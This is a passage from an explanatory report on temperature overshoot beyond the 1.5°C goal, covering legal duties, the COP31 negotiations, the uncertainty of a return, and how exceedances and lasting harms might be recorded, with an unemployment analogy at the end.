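She mainly concludes that the Court strengthened the duties on paper, but the treaty's supervisory bodies cannot enforce the new parts. The expert reviewers who check countries' reports may not judge whether a plan is adequate. The compliance committee can act when a country fails to submit a plan, and it has taken up such failures by 171 parties, but it may not examine what the plans contain. The five-yearly global stocktake considers only collective progress. Country B in the example would face no objection from any of the three, so for now the question of breach will mostly come up in the courts.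 Most national targets for 2035 are not compatible with 1.5°C.

### Whether irreversible harm limits lawful overshoot

The permissive reading has another limit besides the 2°C ceiling. Haomiao Du, who teaches climate law at Utrecht University, sets it out in Völkerrechtsblog's *Still Want to Retain the 1.5-Degree Target?* (2026). Du first argues that an overshoot ending before 2100 could count as "alternative compliance" with the goal, because the treaty does not prescribe how to keep warming to 1.5°C and poorer countries that have emitted little can fairly claim some of the remaining emissions. Holding everyone to a path with almost no overshoot would leave those countries hardly any.

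But Du regards the 1.5°C limit as a means to the UN climate convention's goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate, and states have to interpret the treaty in good faith with that goal in mind. Returning to 1.5°C after causing irreversible losses would meet the temperature limit but defeat its purpose. Du concludes that an overshoot is lawful only so far as states also meet their obligations to prevent irreversible harm to ecosystems and later generations.

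This seems right as a principle but very hard to apply. Some of the systems Du lists, including tropical coral reefs and the Greenland ice sheet, may reach a tipping point at around 1.5°C, so if any irreversible loss made an overshoot unlawful, almost no overshoot could be lawful. If only avoidable losses count, a court has to decide which losses a state could have foreseen and prevented, but for 11 of the 16 tipping elements Du mentions, scientists have only low to medium confidence about where the threshold is or when the world would cross it.

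Du's more usable suggestion is to look at what governments do before an overshoot. A state that licenses new fossil fuel extraction, or relies heavily on removing carbon dioxide later, may be deliberately locking in an overshoot, which Du considers likely to fall short of the stringent standard of care. A court could apply this test in 2027 without waiting to see whether temperatures return in 2090. Looking at conduct also supports Du's claim that exceeding 1.5°C makes each state's duties stricter, because the Court's standard of care depends on urgency and the risk of harm, and both increase with warming.

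### The political uses of a temporary exceedance

In *Define limits for temperature overshoot targets* (2017), Oliver Geden and Andreas Löschel warned that overshoot scenarios could give governments political flexibility. They asked scientists to set clear limits on the magnitude, duration and timing of an overshoot so that governments would remain accountable. For example, a minister who misses a 2030 target can say that the country is still on a 1.5°C path because later governments will remove the excess. Nobody can disprove this for decades, and by then someone else will be in office. Reisinger and colleagues raised much the same objection in 2025.

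Since 2017, the overshoot that people describe as aligned with the Paris goal has grown from about 0.1°C to as much as 0.3°C. Each increase was reasonable given the paths still available at the time, but the treaty sets no maximum overshoot, so it doesn't prevent another increase.

Someone who accepts all of this can still want warming brought back down to 1.5°C. Climate Analytics points out that falling temperatures reduce long-term sea-level rise and the risk of crossing tipping points, and that removing carbon dioxide from the air also makes the oceans less acidic. A government that reverses warming therefore prevents harm, even if an earlier government was wrong to let temperatures rise. The law of state responsibility is similar. Among the consequences of a wrongful act, the ICJ lists a continuing duty to perform the original obligation, along with duties to stop the wrongful conduct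 and make reparation. A state that breaks an obligation must still fulfil it, although doing so late does not erase the breach.

The objection is to using a single label for both the exceedance and the return. If the only entry in the public record is "consistent with 1.5°C", a planned return can hide the exceedance. Recording the year warming crossed the limit, the peak, and the year of return, or the fact that there hasn't been one, would let a government take credit for the return without hiding the exceedance. This would not solve the problem of crediting a return that nobody has yet achieved, and it is uncertain whether people can remove enough carbon dioxide to achieve it.

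For the same reason, "Will the world miss the Paris goal by 2050?" would be a poor forecasting question. Suppose warming passes 1.5°C in 2030 and is 1.7°C and falling in 2050. A forecaster who reads the goal strictly would expect the question to resolve yes. One who accepts a temporary exceedance would say it is too early to tell, and one who thinks the real goal is 2°C would say no. They could agree on every temperature and still disagree about the answer. A question writer can avoid this by setting separate resolution criteria for the crossing and the return, each with a date.

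### From Belém to Antalya

Governments' joint texts come closer to describing overshoot than the treaty does. At COP30, the annual UN climate conference held in Belém in 2025, governments resolved to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C and "to limit both the magnitude and the duration of any temperature overshoot". Hindustan Times' *Negotiators in last-ditch bid for climate deal* quotes the phrase from the draft released shortly before the final session. The phrase includes the two quantities that Geden and Löschel wanted scientists to constrain, but gives no figure for either. The word "any" also leaves open whether there will be an overshoot.

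COP31 opened in Antalya, Türkiye, on 9 November 2026, two months after UNEP had said that warming would pass 1.5°C. Delegates disagreed about how to respond. Midway through the talks, the Straits Times reported that, according to a summary of negotiating positions it had seen, some countries wanted the final text to affirm 1.5°C as the "right goal", and there was a push for language about returning to it "as soon as possible". Observers told the newspaper that others saw an opportunity to drop the figure, including the Arab Group and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes India and Saudi Arabia.

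This division is partly about money. Jasper Inventor, who led the Greenpeace delegation, said some developing countries feared that a stronger reference to 1.5°C would bring more pressure to cut emissions without more help to pay for it. Palau's president, Surangel Whipps Jr, told the conference that 1.5°C was not "an abstract target" for a country threatened by rising seas. Some negotiators privately doubted that the goal was still realistic but were reluctant to give up a figure they considered essential for driving fast emissions cuts.

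The chairs tried to bridge these positions in the draft of 19 November, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). Governments would have expressed "deep concern that global peak warming is projected to exceed 1.5°C" and reaffirmed their resolve to pursue efforts towards 1.5°C and to limit the magnitude and duration of any overshoot. The draft also recognised that overshoot would bring impacts that are "in some cases irreversible", and called for a high-level dialogue on the scientific findings about overshoot and their implications.

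The wording treats exceedance as a projection and the goal as unchanged, and these paragraphs don't call the goal missed. The same draft does say that an older target was missed: developed countries were supposed to cut their emissions by 25% to 40% from the 1990 level by 2020, "which was not achieved". Both goals have a number, but the older one also had a date and a specific group of countries to hold responsible, whereas the 1.5°C goal has no date and is shared by everyone.

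The chairs' last draft, published early on 22 November, was more definite about timing. It said peak warming was expected to exceed 1.5°C "in the next few years" and scheduled the overshoot dialogue for COP32 in Addis Ababa in 2027, according to ABC Color's *El nuevo borrador de COP31 incluye implícitamente los fósiles* (2026). Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that the draft also reaffirmed the 1.5°C goal.

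Governments never adopted any of these drafts. Such decisions need consensus, and on 22 November Murat Kurum, the Turkish minister presiding, told the closing session that there was none, so "these decisions have not been adopted", as quoted in 1news.az's *COP31 climate talks in Antalya collapse without agreement*. The proposed Antalya Pact therefore "has no standing", according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). The conference did adopt decisions on several separate items.

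Overshoot was not the main reason for the collapse. Olive Oil Times' *COP31 Ends Without Climate Agreement as Divisions Deepen Over Fossil Fuels* reports that the EU, the UK, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected a text that did not mention fossil fuels, while Russia and a group of 22 Arab countries opposed any explicit reference to phasing them out. Business Standard's *Failure of COP31 talks exposes hard limits of climate cooperation* (2026) adds that the EU and vulnerable countries refused to endorse the draft's support for carbon capture, which Saudi Arabia wanted. The EU had also ruled out new climate finance before the talks began.

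Delegates disagreed about which of these disputes mattered most. Wopke Hoekstra, the EU's climate commissioner, denied that the talks had failed over finance, but officials from the poorest countries and the African Union said the EU had come intending not to honour its earlier promises (Dinakar, 2026, *EU, Russia and Arab states derail COP31 talks*). Hoekstra did complain that the draft offered no "credible response to the overshoot", but he was objecting to weak action on emissions, not arguing about whether a return to 1.5°C would satisfy the treaty.

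India addressed the question of fault more directly. Speaking for the Like-Minded Developing Countries, which had been willing to accept the text, it asked whose emissions had used up the world's carbon budget and complained that the draft played down developed countries' responsibility. India was treating the approaching exceedance as a failure by particular states, which can't be recorded in a statement about a collective goal.

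The planned talks about what countries must do after warming passes 1.5°C will have to wait until COP32, according to the Hindustan Times editorial *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action*. Obligations from earlier summits remain in force, including the Belém commitment to limit the magnitude and duration of any overshoot. That commitment sets no maximum peak and no date for the return.

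## How can anyone tell that an exceedance is temporary before the return?

Nobody can tell from temperature records alone whether an exceedance is temporary. When warming passes 1.5°C around 2030, the measurements will look the same whether it later falls back to that level or stays above it for centuries. In the meantime, people have only forecasts of a return and promises to bring one about.

### Two paths that start the same way

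The invented path described earlier crosses 1.5°C in 2030, peaks at 1.8°C in 2055 and returns to 1.5°C in 2090. Suppose a second path matches it until 2055 and then stays at 1.8°C. With a 2100 deadline, the first is an overshoot and the second is a permanent exceedance, but the two are identical for their first 25 years above the limit.

The paths would also be hard to tell apart for some time after 2055. The first path cools by a little under 0.1°C per decade, and single years can differ from the trend by more than that, as 2024 did. A few cool years around 2060 could be the start of a decline or only chance variation.

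Climate scientists reduce this noise by averaging over twenty years, but that means waiting for the data. Chris Stokes, who studies glaciers at Durham University, explained the delay in *'Every fraction of a degree matters'*, an interview with the legal news site JURIST. The official year of exceedance is the midpoint of a 20-year period whose average is above the limit, so nobody could confirm a crossing in 2030 until 2040. A return would take just as long to confirm. If warming fell back to 1.5°C in 2095, scientists using the 20-year average couldn't confirm it until 2105, five years after the 2100 deadline. They can get a faster answer by estimating human-caused warming directly, but that answer depends partly on their statistical methods.

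Emissions provide earlier evidence. If people were still emitting twenty billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year in 2060, warming would not be about to fall, however cool the last few years had been. But emissions data can only support a forecast. A return is *observed* when measurements show that warming is back at the limit, *projected* when a model predicts it from assumptions about future emissions, and *promised* when a government says it intends to bring it about. Politicians and journalists can easily describe all three as "returning to 1.5°C".

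### What a return requires

Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so peak warming depends mainly on how much of it people emit before they reach net zero, the point at which they remove as much as they still emit. To lower temperatures afterwards, they generally have to remove more than they emit, year after year (net-negative emissions). All the scenarios that return to 1.5°C by 2100 rely on this in the second half of the century, according to JPI Climate's *10 Years after the Paris Agreement* (2026). Deep cuts in methane and other gases also help.

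UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* estimates what this would take. In its lowest-overshoot scenario, countries cut greenhouse gas emissions by 69% between 2025 and 2040, and remove and permanently store about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide over the century. The Mail & Guardian (2026) compares this amount to about eight years of global carbon dioxide emissions and reports that UNEP is unsure whether people can remove that much.

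Even if countries did all this, they would have only about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. UNEP's summary, reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), also gives a 66% chance of limiting the peak to 1.7–1.8°C, so even the best path UNEP could find leaves about a one in three chance of a higher peak.

UNEP's 50% odds of a return by 2100 also assume that governments follow the path, so they are not the overall probability of a return. Whether governments will follow it is the harder question. If a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that they will, her probability of a return by 2100 is about 10%, plus whatever small chance the slower paths offer.

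Removing carbon dioxide cannot make up for a much higher peak. Reversing each 0.1°C of warming means removing about five years' worth of current global emissions, according to IIASA's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*, an account of UNEP's 2025 report. Even optimistic growth in removals would probably lower temperatures by no more than a few tenths of a degree this century, UNEP wrote in *Limiting Overshoot*, as quoted by Argus Media. UNEP considers a return to 1.5°C this century credible only if the peak stays well below 2°C. In Science Media Centre's *UN Environment Programme*, Sam Dean, chief scientist for future climate at Earth Sciences New Zealand, says warming is unlikely to stay below 2°C on current progress. If he is right, a return by 2100 is very unlikely.

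The projected peak also changes as governments delay. Rogelj (2026), who contributed to the October report, explained that it assumed limits on how fast clean energy and carbon storage could grow in the near term, based on current trends and planned projects, as well as limits to protect biodiversity and food security. These constraints and a later start raised the lowest projected peak from 1.6°C to between 1.7°C and 1.8°C. As a result, the gap between countries' pledges and the 2035 benchmark shrank, which Rogelj warned was not a sign of progress. Projections can therefore continue to show a return for years while the exceedance gets larger.

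### Why a projected decline might not happen

Carl-Friedrich Schleussner, who thinks countries have a duty to return within this century, has also warned against counting on it. In a 2024 article in Nature, he and his colleagues asked how much carbon dioxide people might have to remove to be at 1.5°C in 2100 on one emissions path, where carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero around mid-century. In the median case, warming on this path peaks close to 1.5°C without any net-negative emissions.

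The researchers ran the path through a simplified climate model 2,237 times, each time with a different but physically plausible response to the same emissions. In some runs warming peaked below 1.5°C, so no extra removal was needed. In others it passed 1.5°C and kept rising after emissions reached net zero. The net removal needed ranged from zero to 400 billion tonnes in the middle half of the runs and was higher in the top quarter.

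Removing 400 billion tonnes between 2060 and 2100 would require removing ten billion a year, on top of whatever is needed to cancel out remaining emissions. Methods other than planting and restoring forests currently remove about two million tonnes a year, one five-thousandth of the required rate. Schleussner and his colleagues expect limits on land use, concerns about fairness and public opposition to restrict removal even if engineers could build enough capacity.

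Every run used the same emissions, so the spread in the results came entirely from uncertainty about how the climate responds. A government could carry out its plan perfectly and still not see temperatures return as it had projected. The IPCC's figures for the size of an overshoot are also medians, so warming could exceed them.

The study acknowledges that its simplified models have little data on how the climate behaves when people remove carbon dioxide on this scale, and that the more complex models used to calibrate them may miss sudden carbon releases from thawing permafrost or extreme fires. The path's median peak is also near 1.5°C, which is lower than the peak of any path the world can still take. The same uncertainty now applies to a path that already needs 320 billion tonnes of removals.

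The study doesn't show that a return is unlikely, and it still calls on governments to pursue one. It recommends cutting emissions quickly and building the capacity to remove several hundred billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in case the climate responds worse than expected. It also argues that a possible decline many decades from now may be of little use to people planning how to adapt today. For example, an engineer designing a sea wall in 2035 can't choose a lower height on the chance that temperatures might fall in 2085.

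### The case for more hope

Climate Analytics thinks a return is well within reach if governments try hard enough. *Rescuing 1.5°C* (Grant, Forner and colleagues, 2025) models the "highest possible ambition" that countries could pursue from 2025. According to JURIST, warming in this scenario stays above 1.5°C for 40 years, peaks at around 1.7°C and falls to about 1.2°C by 2100.

Climate Analytics published a new report during COP31 in which warming reaches the same peak and returns below 1.5°C by 2100, mainly through a rapid phase-out of fossil fuels and deep cuts in methane. In the press release, *Way back from climate overshoot is clear, feasible and necessary*, the institute's chief executive, Bill Hare, said that the size and length of the exceedance were "a political choice".

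Hare had already criticised UNEP's *Limiting Overshoot* on the day it came out. In Climate Analytics' *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), he said it described the dangers well but did "a poor job of showing us that there is a way out" and risked becoming a call to apathy. The institute found only one passing reference to phasing out fossil fuels, and complained that UNEP had sidelined studies in which many sectors reach zero emissions by mid-century without relying on removals to offset remaining emissions.

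This criticism has some merit, because the return depends on what people do, and a pessimistic forecast could help bring about the failure it predicts. The institute's pathway also partly addresses Schleussner's concern, because aiming for 1.2°C leaves a margin of 0.3°C. Warming could still be below 1.5°C in 2100 if the climate turned out somewhat more sensitive than expected. UNEP's path has almost no margin, which is why its odds are only about even.

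But "feasible" here means that researchers have modelled a route governments could take, and so far governments haven't taken it. The 2025 study assumed that countries would begin their highest possible effort that year, but global emissions hardly changed in 2025. Researchers at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) co-wrote that study, and in PIK's *The road (back) to Paris*, scientists describe the return as within reach but "extremely challenging". Hare and Schleussner can therefore both be right. Governments might still be able to bring warming back down, but it's too early to count on that.

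### Words that assume the return

Law professor Ted Parson objected to the word "overshoot" in Legal Planet's *The Climate Overshoot Commission Releases its Report* (2023). He had been a senior adviser to the commission, an international panel of former ministers and other prominent figures. He argued that the word makes sense for model results because the modeller can see the whole path, including the return. Applied to the real world, it suggests that warming will eventually come back below the limit after exceeding it, as if the return were automatic or easy, when only the initial exceedance is likely.

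Parson thought the IPCC's categories added to this impression. He called its 0.1°C and 0.3°C bands "a definitional artifact", though a reader might take them to mean that larger overshoots are unlikely. The IPCC classed a scenario as overshoot only if it returned to 1.5°C by 2100, and scenarios that peaked higher than about 1.8°C didn't have time to do so.

Because the definition of "overshoot" includes the return, nobody can know that the period after 2030 is an overshoot until warming is back at 1.5°C. This is a strong objection to using the word for anything still in progress. "Exceedance" avoids the problem because it leaves open whether a return will follow. Laurence Tubiana, France's special representative for the 2015 Paris climate conference, used it in *Keeping to 1.5C of warming is no longer possible* (2026) for a sustained breach "before any possible return".

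Other experts still use "overshoot" in its dictionary sense, which includes exceedances that may never end. Debra Roberts, who co-wrote UNEP's September report, said governments' ambition would determine whether "overshoot lasts for decades or lasts for millennia" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026).

The Climate Action Tracker, a project that assesses governments' climate policies, goes further in its *Warming Projections Global Update* (November 2026), warning that the world is heading for "irrecoverable overshoot". It says the world would "permanently overshoot" the 1.5°C limit even if governments kept every pledge. The IPCC defines overshoot as temporary, so both phrases are contradictory, and "permanent exceedance" would be clearer.

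The Tracker projects 2.7°C of warming in 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.1°C if they also meet their binding long-term targets. Its most optimistic scenario, which includes every announced net-zero pledge, projects 1.9°C in 2100. To keep the overshoot as low as is still achievable, countries would have to cut emissions by around 4% a year until 2030, 7% a year in the early 2030s and 9% a year from 2035 to 2050.

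Even so, "permanently" states a forecast as if it were a fact. The Tracker's optimistic scenario has a range of 1.5°C to 2.4°C, so a return by 2100 is just possible. "Irrecoverable" is stronger still, because it also rules out a return in the following centuries. The Tracker urges governments to bring warming down to around 1.2°C to 1.3°C by 2100, and its warning applies only if they don't change course. Treating the exceedance as permanent because current pledges don't bring warming back to 1.5°C is the same mistake as treating it as temporary because a model shows a return.

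### How far states may rely on future removal

Many governments build promised carbon dioxide removal into their climate plans, and lawyers have started to ask how far the law allows this. *Legal guardrails on states’ dependence on carbon dioxide removal* (Rajamani, White and colleagues, 2026) bases its answer on due diligence, the duty of care for which the International Court of Justice set a stringent standard.

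The researchers conclude that states must minimise the magnitude and duration of any overshoot. This favours paths with deep early emissions cuts, because relying more on carbon removals raises the risk of warming further past the limit. A government that plans to use removals must also disclose how much it relies on them and why it expects to achieve them. The Court said that states should use technologies that pose further risks "with prudence and caution". Judges in Germany and the Netherlands have questioned whether governments should count on future removals in their targets.

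A 2025 review by several of the same researchers found that national plans relied heavily on carbon removal and often did not make clear how much carbon governments would remove or how. The review also tested the IPCC's lowest-overshoot paths with some of the planned removals left out. The paths that depended most on removals then peaked at higher temperatures and stayed above 1.5°C for longer.

The guardrails, which the researchers call "indicative", are their interpretation of the law. Still, the approach lets people assess a promised return long before its deadline. They can check whether a government is cutting emissions now and whether anyone is building the removal capacity its plan requires.

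### A provisional status

Any system for recording exceedances therefore needs a status, such as "exceeded, outcome open", for the time between the crossing and the deadline. Recording "temporarily exceeded" during that time would assume that the return will happen. The table shows possible records, based on 20-year averages, for the invented path that peaks in 2055 and returns in 2090.

| Year of the entry | What observers can confirm | Status | What is still a forecast |
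|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | Warming passed 1.5°C in 2030 | Exceeded, outcome open | The peak and the return |
| 2070 | Warming peaked in 2055 and has begun to fall | Exceeded, outcome open | The return |
| 2100 | Warming was back at 1.5°C in 2090 | Overshoot | Whether it will stay there |

Even if a return looks much more likely in 2070 than it did in 2040, the status stays the same while warming is above the limit. Estimates of the odds belong in a separate entry, with the date and the name of whoever made them. UNEP's estimate of a 50% chance of return for 2100 would go there, along with the condition that countries follow UNEP's path. If next year's estimate is worse, readers can see that only the forecast changed.

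The same rule would apply to job displacement by AI. Suppose unemployment among customer-service workers passes the 8% limit in 2029. A year later, the government announces a retraining scheme, and its economists expect the rate to be back below 8% by 2033. If someone then records the episode as "temporary", later readers can't tell whether the rate actually fell or was only expected to. Officials might also cut unemployment support because of that entry, and the scheme might then fail. An entry of "exceeded, outcome open", with the economists' forecast next to it, would be accurate whatever happened by 2033.

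Observers can record an overshoot as soon as they confirm a return, unless the rules require the indicator to stay within the limit until the deadline. They must wait until the deadline to record a permanent exceedance, even when a return looks hopeless. If warming were 2.4°C in 2095, the probability of being back at 1.5°C by 2100 would be practically zero. Observers would record that probability in the forecast entry and leave the status open for another five years.

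## What remains lost after the temperature comes back?

If warming follows the invented path and returns to 1.5°C in 2090, observers can correctly record a temperature overshoot, but that record will describe little of the state of the world in 2090. As Reisinger and colleagues write, bringing warming back down "does not cancel out the failure" to stay below the limit. The sea will be higher than if warming had never passed 1.5°C, and it will still be rising. The people who died in the heatwaves of the 2050s will still be dead. A child who went hungry during a drought in 2055 will be in her thirties and may still be in worse health because of it.

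### Temperature is only part of the risk

Reisinger and colleagues use an IPCC framework that divides climate risk into four parts. The *hazard* is the damaging event or trend, such as a drought or a rising sea. *Exposure* is how many people, buildings or ecosystems are in its way, and *vulnerability* is how easily it harms them. *Responses* covers harm from what people do about climate change, such as planting a forest on land a village needs for food.

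Cooling the planet directly reduces some hazards, but not the other parts of risk. To show how those parts could change the result, the researchers describe four cases in which warming returns to 1.5°C and compare each with a world that never exceeded that level. The cases are illustrations, not projections. The researchers think there is too little evidence to estimate how large these risks would be after an overshoot.

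Droughts mostly ease as temperatures fall, but a run of failed harvests during the hot decades leaves families poorer and children undernourished. A drought in 2095 could therefore do more damage than one in 2030 even if it is no more severe, because the people it hits have less to fall back on.

Sea-level rise, the second case, continues after temperatures fall. Coasts keep eroding and flooding, and more people and property come within reach of the water.

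In the third case, the climate hazard to an ecosystem falls back to what it would have been without the overshoot, but the effort to cool the planet does harm of its own. Planting forests or energy crops to remove carbon dioxide takes a lot of land, which puts more pressure on ecosystems that heat has already damaged. *Global consequences of climate overshoot pathways* (Dodds, Vaughan and Hayman, 2024), a study commissioned by the UK government, models a return from 1.9°C to 1.5°C by 2100. The return requires removing up to 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, compared with about 2 billion tonnes removed by tree planting today, and some of this removal would compete with farming and conservation for land. *Risks to biodiversity from temperature overshoot pathways* (Meyer, Bentley and colleagues) also warns that widespread removal would threaten wildlife by changing how people use land.

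In the fourth case, the hopeful one, heatwaves become less severe again, and governments have improved housing and health care in the meantime. Fewer people might then die from heat than if warming had never exceeded 1.5°C. But some people still die in the hot decades who would otherwise have lived.

This case is a weak argument for tolerating an overshoot. The benefit comes from better housing and health care, which governments could also provide without the extra warming. The overshoot helps only if it pushes them to make these improvements when they otherwise wouldn't have. Repeated disasters could just as easily leave a poor country with less money to adapt.

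### How different effects respond to cooling

Some effects reverse along with the temperature. Dodds and colleagues ran their path with the 1.9°C peak through the UK Earth System Model, a detailed simulation of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and living things. Around 2060, most land areas were 0.5°C to 1.0°C hotter than in a simulation that never exceeded 1.5°C. By the last decade of the century that difference had nearly vanished, except in the far north.

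Rainfall in parts of the tropics differed by up to 20% between the two paths at the end of the century, but the team had run each path only four times and couldn't rule out chance.

A return in the global average can also hide regional differences. In their 2024 Nature article, Schleussner and colleagues used two other climate models to compare a world that stabilised near 1.5°C with one that warmed about 1.5°C more before coming back. In one model, the North Atlantic and nearby parts of Europe cooled for a time after the overshoot and later warmed again, because the ocean currents that carry heat north were slow to recover. The pattern was weaker in the other model, where the currents recovered about a century after peak warming. These simulated overshoots were at least five times as large as the one on UNEP's best remaining path, so the regional differences on that path would probably be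 smaller. Still, the researchers concluded that the global average is a poor guide to regional climate after warming peaks.

A second group of effects reverses only after a delay. Arctic sea ice recovers fairly quickly, years to decades after temperatures fall. In the UK simulations, global warming at the end of the century was about the same with and without the overshoot, but Arctic ice loss was 40% with it and 30% without it. The ice had begun to recover by then.

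Wildlife would remain at risk after temperatures came back down. According to EcoWatch's *Biodiversity Risks to Linger at Least a Half Century After Global Temperature*, Meyer and his colleagues found that if warming temporarily exceeded 2°C, species would face temperatures outside the range they can tolerate for 100 to 130 years, about twice as long as the overshoot itself.

Sea-level rise is in a third group of effects, which keep growing after temperatures fall, but more slowly than if temperatures had stayed high. The deep ocean keeps absorbing heat and land ice keeps melting for centuries while the planet remains warmer than it was before industrialisation. Schleussner and colleagues estimate that the sea would rise by about 80 cm by 2300 even without an overshoot, and that each century above 1.5°C adds roughly 40 cm. These are central estimates, and the rise could be around three times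 as large at the upper end of their range. They warn that the 40 cm figure comes from scenarios in which temperatures fall slowly and steadily, so it may not hold for a much shorter or sharper overshoot.

Other effects never reverse. Deaths and extinctions are the clearest examples, and crossing a climate tipping point can cause further permanent losses. Dodds and colleagues expect extinctions to be much more likely with an overshoot, but they don't estimate how many there would be. Their nearest figure is that 18% of insect species would lose more than half their range at 2°C of warming, compared with 6% at 1.5°C.

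That comparison is between two levels of warming, so it doesn't show how a path that exceeds the limit and returns differs from one that stays below it. An insect that loses half its range may also later recolonise some of it. *Biodiversity risks to linger at least a half century after global temperature* (World Economic Forum, 2022) describes research by Meyer and his colleagues that addresses permanence more directly. In a quarter of the areas they covered, the chances of reversing the damage to species were uncertain or nonexistent.

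Whether a loss counts as permanent or as a long delay depends partly on how long people are prepared to wait. Mountain glaciers can regrow, but very slowly. Schuster, Maussion and colleagues (2025), in *Irreversible glacier change and trough water for centuries after overshooting 1.5 °C*, simulated warming that peaks at 3.0°C and then returns to below 1.5°C. In their simulation, the world's glaciers had lost an extra 11% of their mass by 2500 than if warming had never exceeded 1.5°C. According to the Natural History Museum, the large polar glaciers would still be melting in 2500 and would stabilise only after thousands of years.

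The researchers are careful to call these changes irreversible "over centuries". The loss is permanent for a family living below a glacier in 2100, but a geologist might call it temporary. Anyone who records an effect as irreversible therefore needs to give a date, just as the definition of overshoot needs a return deadline.

### Comparing the overshoot with both alternatives

An overshoot is usually worse than never exceeding 1.5°C, because some losses remain, but usually better than staying above 1.5°C, because later generations face less heat and slower sea level rise. Any judgment of an overshoot therefore has to state which comparison it uses. This table makes both comparisons for the effects just described.

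| Effect | Compared with never exceeding 1.5°C | Compared with staying above 1.5°C |
|---|---|---|
| Land temperature after the return | About the same, except in the far north | Lower |
| Arctic sea ice | Less ice until it recovers | More ice, after a delay |
| Sea level in 2300 | About 40 cm higher for each century of overshoot | About 40 cm lower |
| Extinctions | More | The same until temperatures diverge, probably fewer afterwards |

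Schleussner and colleagues also compared sea-level rise on paths where warming falls by 0.03°C to 0.04°C per decade with paths where it stays at its peak. Adding up their central estimates for an overshoot that lasts a century gives a rough total for sea-level rise by 2300: about 80 cm if warming never exceeded 1.5°C, 120 cm if it exceeded 1.5°C and returned, and 160 cm if it stayed at its peak.

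Like the yes-or-no questions about unemployment, a register with only two categories has to group the middle world with one of the others. If it records whether warming was within 1.5°C in 2300, the worlds with 80 cm and 120 cm get the same entry, and the 40 cm that the exceedance added goes unrecorded. If it records whether warming ever exceeded 1.5°C, the worlds with 120 cm and 160 cm get the same entry, and the 40 cm that the return prevented goes unrecorded.

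This could affect what governments do. Under the first question, a government still below the limit gets no credit for staying there if it expects a later government to bring warming back down. Under the second, a government already above the limit gets no credit for returning. In both cases, the record gives the government no incentive to do something that would spare people harm.

Researchers can also leave out one of the comparisons, as Dodds and colleagues did when they compared their overshoot paths only with a path that never exceeds 1.5°C. Overshooting cost the world more under almost every set of assumptions. It was cheaper only when they assumed very low climate damage, gave cleaner air no value, and gave costs far in the future much less weight than present ones.

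That is a good argument against exceeding 1.5°C. But warming is about to pass that level, so governments also need to know whether returning is worth the cost, and they can't learn that from this comparison. Dodds and colleagues recognise this gap and recommend comparing overshoots with paths that settle at 2°C, 3°C or 4°C.

Reisinger and colleagues think there is no single answer to whether the world should return from 1.7°C to 1.5°C or stay at 1.7°C. Less warming would reduce most climate risks, but the extra carbon removal needed could take land from farmers and wildlife. A country that floods easily and a country with little spare farmland could reasonably prefer different paths.

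Glaciers are another exception to the usual ranking. A regrowing glacier holds back water that would otherwise flow into rivers. Schuster and colleagues found that where this happens, the flow from glaciers falls further than if the ice had merely stopped shrinking, an effect they call "trough water". For decades to centuries after peak warming, glaciers in half the river basins they studied supplied less water than they would have without an overshoot. A scientist measuring the ice would see it recovering while farmers downstream were still getting less water.

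### Recording the indicator and the harm separately

Anyone recording a recovery should therefore state whether the indicator recovered, the affected people or systems did, or both. After the droughts in the first case, rainfall might be back to normal while the families who lost their farms are still poor. Outcomes for people can also recover before the indicator does. Dodds and colleagues note that people have tended to become less susceptible to heat as their bodies adjusted and they installed more cooling. Annual heat deaths could therefore fall to their earlier level while temperatures are still above the limit.

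A fall in annual deaths would show that people are now safer, but it wouldn't repair the harm to families who had already lost someone. Annual deaths are closer to what people care about than global temperature is. Even with this better indicator, we still need to ask what happened to those who suffered the original harm.

Averages can be especially misleading here because the people in them change. Suppose drought pushes the poverty rate in a farming district from 20% to 35%, and thirty years later it is back at 20%. The families who became poor may have recovered, or they may have moved to a city slum, leaving the better-off behind. Only a study that followed the original families could show which happened.

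The starting point for the comparison also matters. In the UK study, economic development cuts the number of people in extreme poverty from around 700 million in 2020 to between 130 and 160 million in 2050, whether or not warming exceeds 1.5°C. Someone comparing 2050 with 2020 would see a great improvement on either path and could easily miss the people whom the extra warming had kept poor. Finding them requires an estimate of how many people would have been poor without that warming.

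Treating a recovered indicator as proof that the harm is over could prolong the harm. Reisinger and colleagues worry that once temperatures start falling, people will think the danger has passed and give less money to poor countries that still need to adapt. A coastal town would then lose funding for its sea wall while the water was still rising.

For the invented path, the 2100 entry could record that warming had been back at 1.5°C since 2090, that the sea was still rising, and that the families who lost their homes to flooding in the 2060s had not been rehoused.

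## Do job losses from automation reverse, and how would a forecasting question record it?

US unemployment rose above 10% in April 2020 and was back below it by August. The COVID-19 pandemic caused the rise, not AI or any other technology, but the official figures are still useful here because they cover a complete overshoot in a labour market.

The table compares the rates with an invented limit of 10%. The first releases come from the recruitment firm Robert Half's list of official rates, *August 2020 U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics Monthly Jobs Summary* (2020). The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the rates, has since revised three of the five by 0.1 percentage points.

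| Month in 2020 | First release | Revised rate | Points above 10%, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | 14.7% | 14.8% | 4.8 |
| May | 13.3% | 13.2% | 3.2 |
| June | 11.1% | 11.0% | 1.0 |
| July | 10.2% | 10.2% | 0.2 |
| August | 8.4% | 8.4% | None |

A question asking whether US unemployment will be above 10% in any month of 2020 resolves yes, but the same question about December resolves no, because the rate had fallen to 6.7% by then (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2021). A question asking whether the average for the year will be above 10% also resolves no, since the average was 8.1%, according to Ballotpedia News' *U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics releases December 2020 unemployment data*. A question asking for the highest monthly rate of the year resolves to 14.8%, which shows how bad the worst month was but not what happened afterward.

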